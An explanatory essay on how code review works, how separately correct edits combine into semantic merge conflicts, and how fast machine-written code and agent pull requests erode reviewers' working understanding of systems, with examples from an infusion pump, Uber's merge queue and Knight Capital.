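# Fast-changing, machine-written code and the loss of reviewers' understanding

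## How a code change is written, reviewed and merged

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change is added to the code that everyone else on the project works from. Most software keeps changing while it is in use. Its developers repair faults, add functions and adapt it to new devices by editing the codebase, which is all of a system's source code together with its history. Review exists because any of these edits can break something that worked before. Many companies and open-source projects, perhaps most, have some form of review, according to Google's published account of its own engineering practice.

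For most of the history of code review, one person wrote a change and another read it. At several large companies, AI systems now write most new code, and the person who approves a change may be the first human to look at it closely, if anyone does.

### From request to release

Suppose a hospital asks the maker of an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, to have the pump give its low-battery warning thirty minutes before the battery runs out instead of fifteen. A developer at the company works on a private copy of the code, so her changes don't yet affect the mainline, which is the shared, current version. She finds the line that sets the warning time and changes 15 to 30.

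Then she runs the automated tests. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the software with known inputs and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. One for the alarm might simulate a battery with twenty-nine minutes left and check that the alarm sounds. Large projects accumulate thousands of tests, and a server typically runs them again whenever anyone submits a change. Checking for broken old behaviour therefore takes little effort, but the tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to write a test for.

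Next the developer opens a pull request, submitting a proposed set of edits and a short description for review before the edits enter the mainline. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually follows. The developer or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changes and comment on particular lines. The developer replies and revises until the reviewers accept or reject the request, or someone closes it.

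Companies differ in what a reviewer's approval certifies. Google requires approval on three points. Another engineer must agree that the code is comprehensible and does what its author claims, and marks the change "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language must agree that the code follows house style. In practice one colleague often covers all three. An author who is also an owner and has the style qualification needs only a "looks good to me" from one peer, so the minimum is one other person's judgement, even at a company that regards its own review as more thorough than most.

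After approval, the developer merges the change into the mainline, and every colleague who then takes a fresh copy gets it. Two developers' changes can each work alone but fail together, even when their text doesn't conflict. Programmers call this a semantic conflict. The last step is deployment, which puts the new version into use. A web company can deploy minutes after a merge and undo a mistake almost as fast, but the pump maker has to get its new version onto devices in hospital wards.

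### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines the author removed and added, usually with a little of the surrounding text. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied developers at Microsoft whose review tool listed the changed files, gave the author's description, and highlighted the differences in whichever file the reviewer had open.

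The diff for the pump is one line. It matches the request and the alarm test passes, so the reviewer has every reason to approve it. But suppose a start-up routine, in a file that nobody touched, reads the same setting to decide whether the battery holds enough charge to begin treatment. From the next release on, a pump with twenty-five minutes of charge will not start, which the hospital never asked for. The diff doesn't show that routine, so unless a test covers the case, only a reviewer who remembers the routine or looks for it will catch the fault. In this simple example, a text search for the setting's name would find the routine in seconds. Searching helps much less when one part of a system depends on another through timing or an unwritten assumption.

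*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which sets out a plan for bringing AI agents into review, lists judging such ripple effects among the reviewer's hard tasks. It also lists checking whether the change fully meets the original request, which a reviewer cannot tell from the diff alone. A developer who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey said that even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading far more than the change itself.

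### From inspection to lightweight review

Review used to take much more work. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal inspections that IBM had introduced. Each involved four people: a moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the program's designer, the coder who wrote it, and a tester. The full procedure had five steps: an overview (which Fagan thought unnecessary for code, as opposed to designs), individual preparation, a meeting to find errors, rework, and a follow-up to check that every error was gone. Fagan put the pace of a code inspection at about 150 lines an hour. He advised sessions of no more than two hours, at most twice a day, because people became worse at spotting errors after that. At that rate, a team of four could inspect some 600 lines a day. One complete inspection of systems software took 90 to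 100 person-hours.

Inspections could be worth the effort. Fagan reports that inspections of a 4,439-statement business program at the insurer Aetna found 82 percent of all known errors. Tests of the individual parts found the rest, and six months of use turned up no more. The project took 46.5 programmer-days against a forecast of 62. However, this was one program by two programmers, compared with an estimate rather than a control group, and Fagan warned against treating IBM's own figures as representative.

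The procedure scheduled individual preparation as a separate step, with education as its stated objective. Participants studied the material to understand its intent and logic, at roughly 125 lines an hour for code, before the meeting at which they looked for errors.

Few teams could keep up traditional inspections. The meetings were slow and hard to arrange, and Bacchelli and Bird cite a finding that scheduling alone wasted a fifth of the time an inspection took. Inspection was replaced by what they call modern code review, which is informal, runs through a software tool, and happens as a regular part of the work. Reviewers read the diff at their own desks when they have time. *Modern Code Review*, a case study of Google that drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, describes this lightweight kind of review as the norm in a wide range of open-source and industrial projects. Reviewers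 now largely decide for themselves how much to learn about the surrounding system before approving a change.

### What review is for

The obvious purpose of code review is to find defects. Of the 873 programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing, and 39 percent ranked general code improvements, such as readability and consistency, first.

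A second purpose of review is to spread knowledge. Only 8 percent ranked this first, but 16 of the 17 interviewees brought it up, even though the interview guide had no question about it. A senior developer said that a review was not as good as it could have been if the reviewer learned nothing about that area of the code.

Review also spreads responsibility for the code. One manager valued it as a way to prepare "backup developers" for parts of the system that only one or two experts knew. Google says review also reminds engineers that the code belongs to a collective enterprise. Review leaves a record that someone can consult years later to find out why a piece of code looks as it does, and *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists this tracking of reasons among review's benefits.

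Code review serves the first of these purposes, finding defects, less well than its users expect. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments from dozens of Microsoft products and found that 29 percent concerned code improvement and only 14 percent concerned defects. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and only five of the 570 comments were about security. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a similar figure for defects, 15 percent, also from Microsoft. Counting comments is an imperfect measure, since one comment about a dangerous fault can matter as much as fifty about naming, and developers may take more care when they know a colleague will read their work.

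Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that understanding the change is the reviewer's main difficulty. Interviewees raised this unprompted, and when they complained of lack of time, they were usually referring to the time it takes to understand a change. Questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most frequent kind of comment. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Ninety-one percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults.

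This testimony comes from one company in 2012 and records what developers believed about their own reviewing, not how many faults they missed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) similarly found that understanding the code was the main challenge for reviewers across the studies it gathered. It lists missing reasons and unfamiliar code among the frequent causes of confusion.

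Bacchelli and Bird report that when reviewers at Microsoft were confused by a change, they talked to its author in person in roughly 20 to 40 percent of cases. This helps only if the author knows why the change looks the way it does.

### When a machine writes the change

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. Earlier AI tools mostly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, whereas an agent starts from a request in ordinary language. Its language model reads the files that seem relevant, drafts an edit, runs the tests and uses any error messages to try again. Once the tests pass, it can also open the pull request. Given the hospital's request, an agent could do everything the pump developer did, up to and including opening the pull request. The person who typed the request would then be the author in name,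 but might know no more about the start-up routine than the reviewer does.

The companies that build such systems publish self-reported figures on how much code the systems write. Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in the autumn of 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes the April statement by Google's chief executive, which described this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". In October 2026, Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026), published on a Google enthusiasts' site, reported that Pichai no longer considered the percentage a relevant measure, so Google may not publish another figure.

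Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reports higher numbers. In June 2026 it said Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code going into its production codebase, and its leadership estimated more than 90 percent if scripts and experimental code were included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company has since reported, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026 and that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

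Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing behind these numbers does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, and that Anthropic warns in it that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. A change in what the company counted may therefore explain part of the rise from 80 to 90 percent and part of the multiple of 45. Anthropic had reported a multiple of eight for the second quarter, and The Decoder quotes its admission that even this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic also sells Claude as a programming tool, so high figures help advertise it.

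Comparing companies is harder still. Thubron observes in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by* that some count new code, some count shipped code and some count any work in which AI assisted. Microsoft's figure of 20 to 30 percent refers to code in its repositories, which would include years of older work, so it could be well below Google's even if the two companies used AI equally. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest available figure is from a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

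The human role the companies describe matters more here than the exact percentages. Google's engineers approve the code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, under a definition in which a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. As the volume of changes grows, reviewers also have less time to understand them.

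For much software, approving a change the reviewer poorly understands does little harm. If a photo-sharing site misplaces a button, someone notices and the company reverses the change. Safety-critical software, however, can injure or kill people if it fails. Examples include the program that controls a car's brakes and the one inside the infusion pump, where a fault can give a patient too much of a drug or none at all. The company figures don't separate this kind of code from the rest, so they don't show how much of it machines now write.

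The pump's one-line change passed its test, and both its author and its reviewer were satisfied with it, but the device would not start. How can edits that are each correct combine to cause a fault? When a machine wrote the change and a mistake could injure someone, what must the person who approves it understand about the rest of the system?

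## How separately correct edits combine into a fault

In the low-battery example, a new edit broke a start-up routine that was already in the code. Two new edits can break each other in much the same way. Their authors work at the same time, each on a private copy of the mainline, and neither sees the other's changes. Git, the program most teams use to store a codebase's history, then combines the two copies. It compares each with the base, the last version they had in common, and carries over every line that either author changed.

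A textual conflict occurs when two edits change the same or neighbouring lines. Git can't choose between the two versions, so it halts the merge and marks the spot for someone to resolve. This wastes time but makes the conflict hard to miss.

In a build conflict, the edits are in different places, so Git merges them, but the combined program won't compile (the computer can't translate it into a form that runs). *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (Santos de Jesus, Bonifácio and Borba, 2023) gives the example of a developer who changes the inputs a function requires while a colleague, some lines away, adds a call with the old inputs. *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) cites two studies that traced most build conflicts to this pattern, in which one developer removes or changes something that the other's new code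 still uses. Some languages, including Python, don't check for this in advance, so the same mistake appears only when the program runs.

In a semantic conflict, the text merges and the program compiles without any warnings, but the program does the wrong thing when it runs.

### What counts as interference

Two sets of changes conflict when each meets its own specification alone but the merged program doesn't meet both. This is the usual definition, as stated in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023), and it goes back to a 1989 paper by Horwitz and colleagues. Developers rarely write these specifications down, so most researchers look for interference, which is easier to observe. Two edits interfere if the merged program fails to preserve behaviour that one of them established, or behaviour of the base program that neither changed.

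Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, turn this into conditions that a program can check. Take some output x, and run four versions of the program from the same starting state. Write B(x) for the value of x in the base, L(x) and R(x) for its value after one edit or the other ("left" and "right"), and M(x) for its value in the merged program. The merge is free of semantic conflict if the following hold for every output and every starting state:

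- If L(x) ≠ B(x), then M(x) = L(x).
- If R(x) ≠ B(x), then M(x) = R(x).
- If L(x) = R(x) = B(x), then M(x) = B(x).

The merged program has to keep every change made by either edit and leave everything else alone. If the two edits change the same variable to different values, no merged program can keep both changes. *RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) lists this case as a separate type of interference.

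Sousa and colleagues illustrate the definition with two developers who fix the same bug at the same time. Suppose a total comes out one too low. One developer adds 1 near the top of the program, and the other adds 1 near the bottom. Either fix alone is correct, but Git keeps both lines, so the merged program gives a total that is one too high, unlike either developer's version.

Edits can interfere without causing a fault. Santos de Jesus and colleagues describe a function that adds up the corrections a text needs. One developer makes it count surplus spaces, and another makes it count repeated words. The merged total differs from what either version gives alone, so by the definition the edits interfere, but a total that includes both is probably what everyone wanted. Whether interference is a fault depends on what the developers intended, and Da Silva and colleagues point out that no tool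 can determine their intent in general.

### Two deletions

Da Silva and colleagues base their main example on a real merge in Jsoup, a Java library for working with web pages. In their simplified version, a function cleans up text by removing repeated words, removing comments, and then calling a helper that reduces each run of spaces to one. The routine that removes repeated words also calls this helper, so the program does the same work twice.

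Two developers independently notice the waste. One deletes the direct call, and the other deletes the call inside the repeated-words routine. Several unchanged lines separate the deletions, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the result compiles. Now nothing calls the helper, and the surplus spaces stay in the text. A test with a double space in its input would pass on the base and on each developer's version but fail on the merged program.

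Extra spaces are harmless, but the same thing could happen to a safety limit. Suppose the infusion pump refuses any rate above 300 millilitres an hour, and its software checks the rate twice, when a nurse confirms it on the keypad and again just before the motor starts. A developer tidying the keypad code sees that the motor code checks every rate, so she deletes the keypad check. Her reviewer finds the check in the motor code and approves the change. In the same week, a second developer tidying the motor code sees that the keypad code already blocks rates above 300, so he deletes the motor check. His reviewer confirms that the keypad check exists.

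All four people were right about the code in front of them. After the merge, a nurse who types 1,000 instead of 100 gets 1,000. If x is the rate the motor delivers after that slip, then B(x), L(x) and R(x) are all zero and M(x) is 1,000, which breaks the third condition. (A real manufacturer would probably have put in two checks on purpose. A comment in the code that gave the reason might have stopped both deletions.)

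In both of these examples, the authors deleted something they could see. Edits can also conflict when one introduces a rule that the other's author could not have known about. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One edit adds a cache, which temporarily stores prices already looked up, and makes the existing update function clear a stored price whenever that price changes. Another edit, written at the same time, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. After the merge, the price in the database falls from 100 to 80, but the service still returns 100. The second edit was correct in the program its author was working on, which had no cache.

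### How often changes collide

*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports how often changes conflicted in the codebases of Uber's Android and iOS apps over nine months, before the time of coding agents. Changes counted as potentially conflicting if they touched the same logical part of the codebase. A real conflict meant that the earlier changes worked together and the last change worked alone, but all of them combined broke the mainline. The chance of a real conflict was 5 percent with two potentially conflicting changes pending and 40 percent with sixteen.

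"Broke the mainline" here means the program failed to compile or failed an automated check. The figures therefore count build conflicts together with semantic conflicts that a test caught, and leave out semantic conflicts that no test caught.

Estimating the risk for sixteen changes from the risk for two overstates the danger if the risks are assumed to be independent. The last of the sixteen can conflict with any of the fifteen others. If each of those were a separate 5 percent risk, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.95 to the power of 15, or 46 percent, leaving a 54 percent chance of a conflict. Uber saw 40 percent, which would fit a constant risk of about 3.3 percent per pair.

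This is likely because conflicts cluster, though the Uber paper doesn't test that. A change that rewrites a widely used function may clash with five others at once, while a change to a help text may clash with none. Uber's definition also counts only cases where the first fifteen changes worked together, which may exclude some of the most troublesome groups. Two conflicting changes in every five is still a lot for a company that wants to release from the mainline at any moment.

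Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also measured how out of date each change was when its author submitted it. Changes based on a version of the mainline one to ten hours old had a 10 to 20 percent chance of breaking it. That figure includes breakages from ordinary mistakes as well as from conflicts, but the risk rose with the age of the version.

Sometimes no single pair of edits causes the fault. Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app substantially slower. Engineers spent several hours searching the change history for the handful responsible while new changes kept arriving and made the problem worse, and the release was considerably delayed.

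### What happens when changes come faster

The average number of pending changes equals their arrival rate times the average time each stays open. Suppose the pump's dosing code gets ten changes a week, and each stays open for one day of a five-day week. Each new change then arrives while, on average, two others are open. That makes twenty overlapping pairs a week, or about one conflict a week at Uber's rate of 5 percent per pair.

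Now suppose the team makes twenty changes a week and each still stays open for a day. On average four are pending, so each new change overlaps with four open ones instead of two. Because there are also twice as many new changes, the number of overlapping pairs rises to eighty a week and the number of conflicts to four. If the delay stays the same, doubling the rate of changes doubles the overlaps per change and quadruples the conflicts per week.

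| Scenario | Changes per week | Days open | Pending at once | Overlapping pairs per week | Conflicts per week at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Twice the rate | 20 | 1 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| Twice the rate, half the delay | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| Twice the rate, twice the delay | 20 | 2 | 8 | 160 | 8 |
| Twice the rate, over two unrelated parts | 20 | 1 | 2 in each part | 40 | 2 |

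Delay matters as much as the rate of change. When a team produces changes twice as fast, each change is no more exposed to conflict than before if it also merges in half the time. If reviewers fall behind and changes wait twice as long instead, the number of conflicts rises eightfold. This gives teams a reason to hurry review, even when reviewers need time to understand the change.

Conflicts quadruple only if the extra changes land in the same code. If half of them go to an unrelated part, as in the last row, conflicts only double. Modular code, in which parts depend on each other through a few stable connections, also lowers the chance that any two edits interfere. A team that uses agents to start new projects might see hardly any increase.

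The rule is also less reliable at high volumes because it counts clashing pairs, so one broken change that clashes with three others is counted three times. The chance that a pair clashes can also vary. A team could double its output by making each change twice as large, without changing the number of pairs, but each pair would probably be more likely to clash.

### Measurements of coding agents

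Coding agents can open many changes at once, so this arithmetic should matter for them. No one has yet reliably measured how often their changes conflict semantically in everyday work. Some of the available studies measure textual conflicts, and others measure semantic conflicts under artificial conditions.

Changes by agents overlap. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in 2,807 open-source projects. Of these, 79.4 percent were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project. The researchers then replayed merges between pairs of pull requests, taking at most one same-agent pair and one different-agent pair per project so that a few busy projects wouldn't dominate. The text conflicted in 19.8 percent of same-agent pairs and 41.7 percent of different-agent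 pairs. They didn't compile or run the merged programs, so they regard these rates as a lower bound on all conflicts. Their data end in July 2025, and both agents and the ways teams use them have changed a good deal since then.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tried to merge each of 107,026 agent-written pull requests into its target branch and found a textual conflict in 27.67 percent. The sample included only requests that nobody had merged, and developers may have left many of them unmerged because of the conflict, so the rate can't be applied to agents' changes in general. Within the sample, about 10 percent of the smallest requests, with a median of two changed lines, had a conflict, compared with nearly 30 percent of those with a median of 25.

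Xia and colleagues come closest to measuring semantic conflicts. They took 417 pairs of past pull requests from Django, a widely used Python web framework, where each pair had at least one file in common. An agent redid the two tasks in each pair separately, and the researchers merged the results. They counted a test as showing interference only if it passed with each edit alone and failed with both. This happened once in 834 runs.

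Their first attempt had shown far more interference, nearly all of it spurious. They had tested each separate edit with only its own task's tests, but had tested the merged program with both tasks' tests. An edit that broke the other task's tests on its own therefore looked like a conflict between the two edits. Any figure for semantic conflicts is open to this error unless the researchers ran the same tests on every version.

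In a second experiment, a script changed a Django function, for example by renaming it or adding a required input, while an agent that couldn't see the change wrote new code that used the function. The two edits merged without conflict, but the combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short, accurate description of the change, the combined program worked in 89 of 108 runs.

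Xia and colleagues note that neither one in 834 nor 105 in 108 estimates how often conflicts occur in practice. The real pairs came from changes that people had already reviewed and made compatible, and the researchers excluded any pair whose text conflicted. They designed the artificial tasks to clash. The experiments do show that an agent, like a person, can cause a semantic conflict because it doesn't know about the other edit, and that telling it about that edit usually helps.

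Agents don't always coordinate well even when they can message each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same code, chosen so that the work would overlap. With the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that did both jobs. The failures include textual conflicts and features that were simply wrong, so the result is better evidence about teamwork than about semantic conflicts.

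Newer models make the same kind of mistake, at least occasionally. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports a run in which several agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol worked in parallel on one program. One agent called another's module with an input the module didn't accept. Thirty-four tests failed, and 80 minutes passed before a third agent repaired the module.

Knowing that two edits clash may not be enough to repair them. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents each wrote part of a program for recording students' scores, and each had only part of the specification. One stored the students, courses and scores as lists, and the other stored them as lookup tables. A third agent then combined the two. Its version passed 30 of 31 tests when it had the full specification, but only two when it had just a report of the conflicts. This is a single small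 program, but the agent needed to know what the code was supposed to do.

### Merge queues

A server normally tests a change against the mainline as it was when the author last copied it. The mainline may be different by the time the change is merged. A merge queue solves this problem by testing each change together with those ahead of it.

In the simplest version, approved changes wait in a queue. The system applies the first one to the current mainline, compiles the result and runs the tests. If everything passes, the change is merged, and the next one is tested on a mainline that includes it. If something fails, the change goes back to its author. In the pump example, the keypad deletion would be merged first, and the motor deletion would then be tested on a program that no longer had the keypad check. If a test entered a rate of 1,000 and checked what the motor did, it would fail, and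 the second deletion would not be merged.

Testing changes one at a time is safe but slow. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with a thousand changes a day and half an hour of checks for each, the last change would wait more than twenty days. A queue can test changes in batches instead, but then one bad change holds up the whole batch. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, collected changes every few hours and tested them together, which took about four hours. If the tests failed, the queue rejected the entire batch, and people had to work out which change had caused the failure.

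Another approach, the optimistic queue, assumes that every change will pass. If changes A, B and C are waiting, the queue tests A alone, A with B, and all three together, at the same time on different machines. If every test passes, all three can be merged after one round. If A fails, the other two results are useless because both included A, and the queue has to test B alone and B with C. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that GitHub's and GitLab's queues take this approach and that it causes delays when failures are common.

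While Uber's queue tests change A, it can also test B without A, in case A fails. Three waiting changes give seven possible combinations to test, and n changes give 2ⁿ − 1, which soon becomes far too many. A statistical model therefore estimates which results the queue is most likely to need, and those tests run first. The system also identifies which parts of the codebase each change affects, so that changes to unrelated parts don't have to wait for each other. In 2025 it handled tens of thousands of changes a month from more than four thousand engineers.

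A queue like this can guarantee that every version of the mainline compiles and passes its tests, but it can't detect a conflict in behaviour that no test covers. When the first pump developer deletes the keypad check, she will probably also delete its test, since it tests something that no longer exists. If her colleague does the same with the motor check and its test, every remaining test passes, the queue accepts both changes, and the pump has no limit. Only a test of the whole pump, from keypad to motor, would have stopped the second deletion.

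Da Silva and colleagues tried to fill such gaps automatically. Their tool generates tests from the separate versions of a program and runs them on the merged one. Its best configuration found nine of 28 known conflicts, with few false alarms. Santos de Jesus and colleagues instead traced which edited lines can influence which others, without running the program. Their method found more of the interference than generated tests did, but raised many more false alarms. Lira and colleagues later cut the false alarms from a similar method by nearly a third by ignoring edits that only reorganise code.

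### Edits made years apart

The arithmetic of pending changes covers edits that are open at the same time, but a new edit can also interfere with one merged long ago, as in the low-battery example. *DeltaImpactFinder* (Dias, Polito and colleagues, 2015) describes a developer who builds on a logging library, which is code that records messages from a program. To record only certain messages, he adds a filter to the function that records a single message. He leaves alone the function that records many, because it calls the first function for each message. A year later, in a new version of the library, the function for many messages writes them straight to storage. The filter no longer works for those messages, and the developer gets no error message.

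This is the same kind of interference as before, except that the edits are further apart in time, which makes it harder to catch. A pending change is in a list somewhere, and its author is probably at work that day and remembers it. An edit from last year is just part of the code, and any later edit can interfere with it for as long as the code is in use. If no test covers the connection, catching the fault depends on the reviewer's working model, which is what they know about how the system works and why. Makers of safety-critical software are supposed to look for such connections before every change, in a documented search called change impact analysis.

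The stock-trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after several changes, some of them years old, combined. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. According to the SEC, the trouble began with a function called Power Peg in the program that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. This program split a customer's order into smaller ones, and Power Peg counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the program.

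In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. Without the count, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely, but nobody was using it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag was safe as long as Power Peg was gone. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed.

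On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, which had not been updated, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working count, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to roughly four million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight is only partly a case of semantic conflict. The new code apparently worked wherever Knight had installed it, so a merge queue would not have rejected it. The immediate cause was a mistake in copying files, and the SEC charged Knight with lacking controls, such as a way to halt the program when it behaved strangely. But the copying mistake did so much damage because of two earlier decisions that had seemed harmless. If Knight had not moved the count, Power Peg would presumably have stopped once it had filled each order. If Knight had used a new flag instead of reusing an old one, the orders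 would not have switched Power Peg on at all.

Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 that day, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The e-mails could have warned staff, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

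## What a reviewer needs to know, and how it goes out of date

To catch the start-up fault in the infusion pump, the reviewer had to know that a routine in another file reads the low-battery setting. She could not have learned this from the diff. She lacked a working model, meaning knowledge of the system good enough to predict what a change will do. Someone with a working model of the pump's battery code would predict that raising the warning time also raises the charge the pump needs to start. They would not need to remember the routine's name, as long as they knew enough to look for it.

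A reviewer can follow every line of a diff without knowing what the change does to code outside it. Understanding the changed lines is much easier than understanding those effects.

### What documentation leaves out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that a company can't fully pass on the working model to new reviewers by writing it down. His main example is a compiler, the program that translates source code for the computer. A team he calls group A had written one that worked very well. Group B needed a version for a different computer and a slightly larger programming language, and decided to build on A's work. Group A gave them the annotated source code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

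Group B then designed its additions and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, B had overlooked the compiler's existing facilities, which the documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A's members spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

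Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways, and that only someone who knows the design can tell which of them fit it. He doesn't claim that B's patches would have given wrong results.

He called this knowledge a theory, using the word as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did. A person with a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can say how each part of the code relates to the outside world, why the part is the way it is, and how the program could best meet a new demand. In the case of the pump, the programmer would know why its software checks the rate twice.

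To meet a new demand well, a programmer has to see how it resembles something the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes, so no document can contain the whole theory. New programmers acquire it by working closely with people who have it. If the team that has the theory breaks up, Naur considered the program dead. It may still run and produce useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. He thought it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documentation alone.

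His evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Besides the compiler, he describes a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it since its design, and they easily solved problems that had defeated other groups who had only the documentation and some guidance. Both cases come from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, and group B might have done better with more time, since the facilities it missed were in the documents. *Holding A Theory*, by the blogger codepoetics, replies that a program's text does transmit part of the theory, and that language models are unusually good at following its traces in the code, even though they have no theory of their own. The compiler case does support a weaker claim that is enough for code review, namely that a competent programmer can have all the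 documents and still not see what a change will damage.

### Having written the code

People usually build a working model of code by writing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 38 students, academic staff and software developers, of whom 35 finished. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code unaided and another with help from an AI chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in the participant's two pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. Participants didn't know beforehand that they would have to find faults.

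| | Wrote it unaided | Wrote it with AI chat | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Finds that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

A reviewer starts in roughly the position described in the last column, with a task description and somebody else's code. An author who used AI is somewhere in between. Participants who copied more of the AI's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find faults than those who did more of the work themselves.

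Each task was a single small function that the participants had finished shortly before. Writing it without AI took about ten minutes longer on average and saved half a minute of fault-finding later, so for code like this the AI saved time overall. The experiment also tested memory of one function, whereas a reviewer has to predict effects across a system. And it used a chat program, while a coding agent leaves its user with less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot. They also cite a smaller experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, who found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI.

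Authorship is no guarantee of a working model even without AI. Authors forget, and their colleagues change the code after them.

### Lehman's law of familiarity

Meir Lehman began studying how large programs grow while at IBM in the late 1960s, and he proposed a series of laws about it. The fifth, which he named the conservation of familiarity, is about how much change people can absorb. Lehman (1979) states in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* that the amount of change in successive releases of a program is statistically constant.

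He based the law on data from three systems. Growth varied widely from one release to the next, but the average over many releases stayed steady. After a release with a lot of growth, the next usually grew little or not at all, and sometimes the system shrank. Releases that grew by more than about twice the average were minor disasters or worse. They were slow and unreliable, had many faults, and came in late and over budget.

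Lehman's explanation was that people had lost their familiarity with the program. Some time after a release, everyone who works with a program knows it well enough to handle it without much thought. The next release makes it unfamiliar again, even to the programmers who prepared it, since each of them worked on only a small part of the changes. People can absorb a few changes without disruption, but if there are too many, they make mistakes, and the following release has to be a clean-up, which brings the average back down.

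He thought the effort of absorbing a release grows at least with the square of the amount of change in it, because people have to understand each change in the context of all the others. By that rule, four times as much change would take at least sixteen times the effort.

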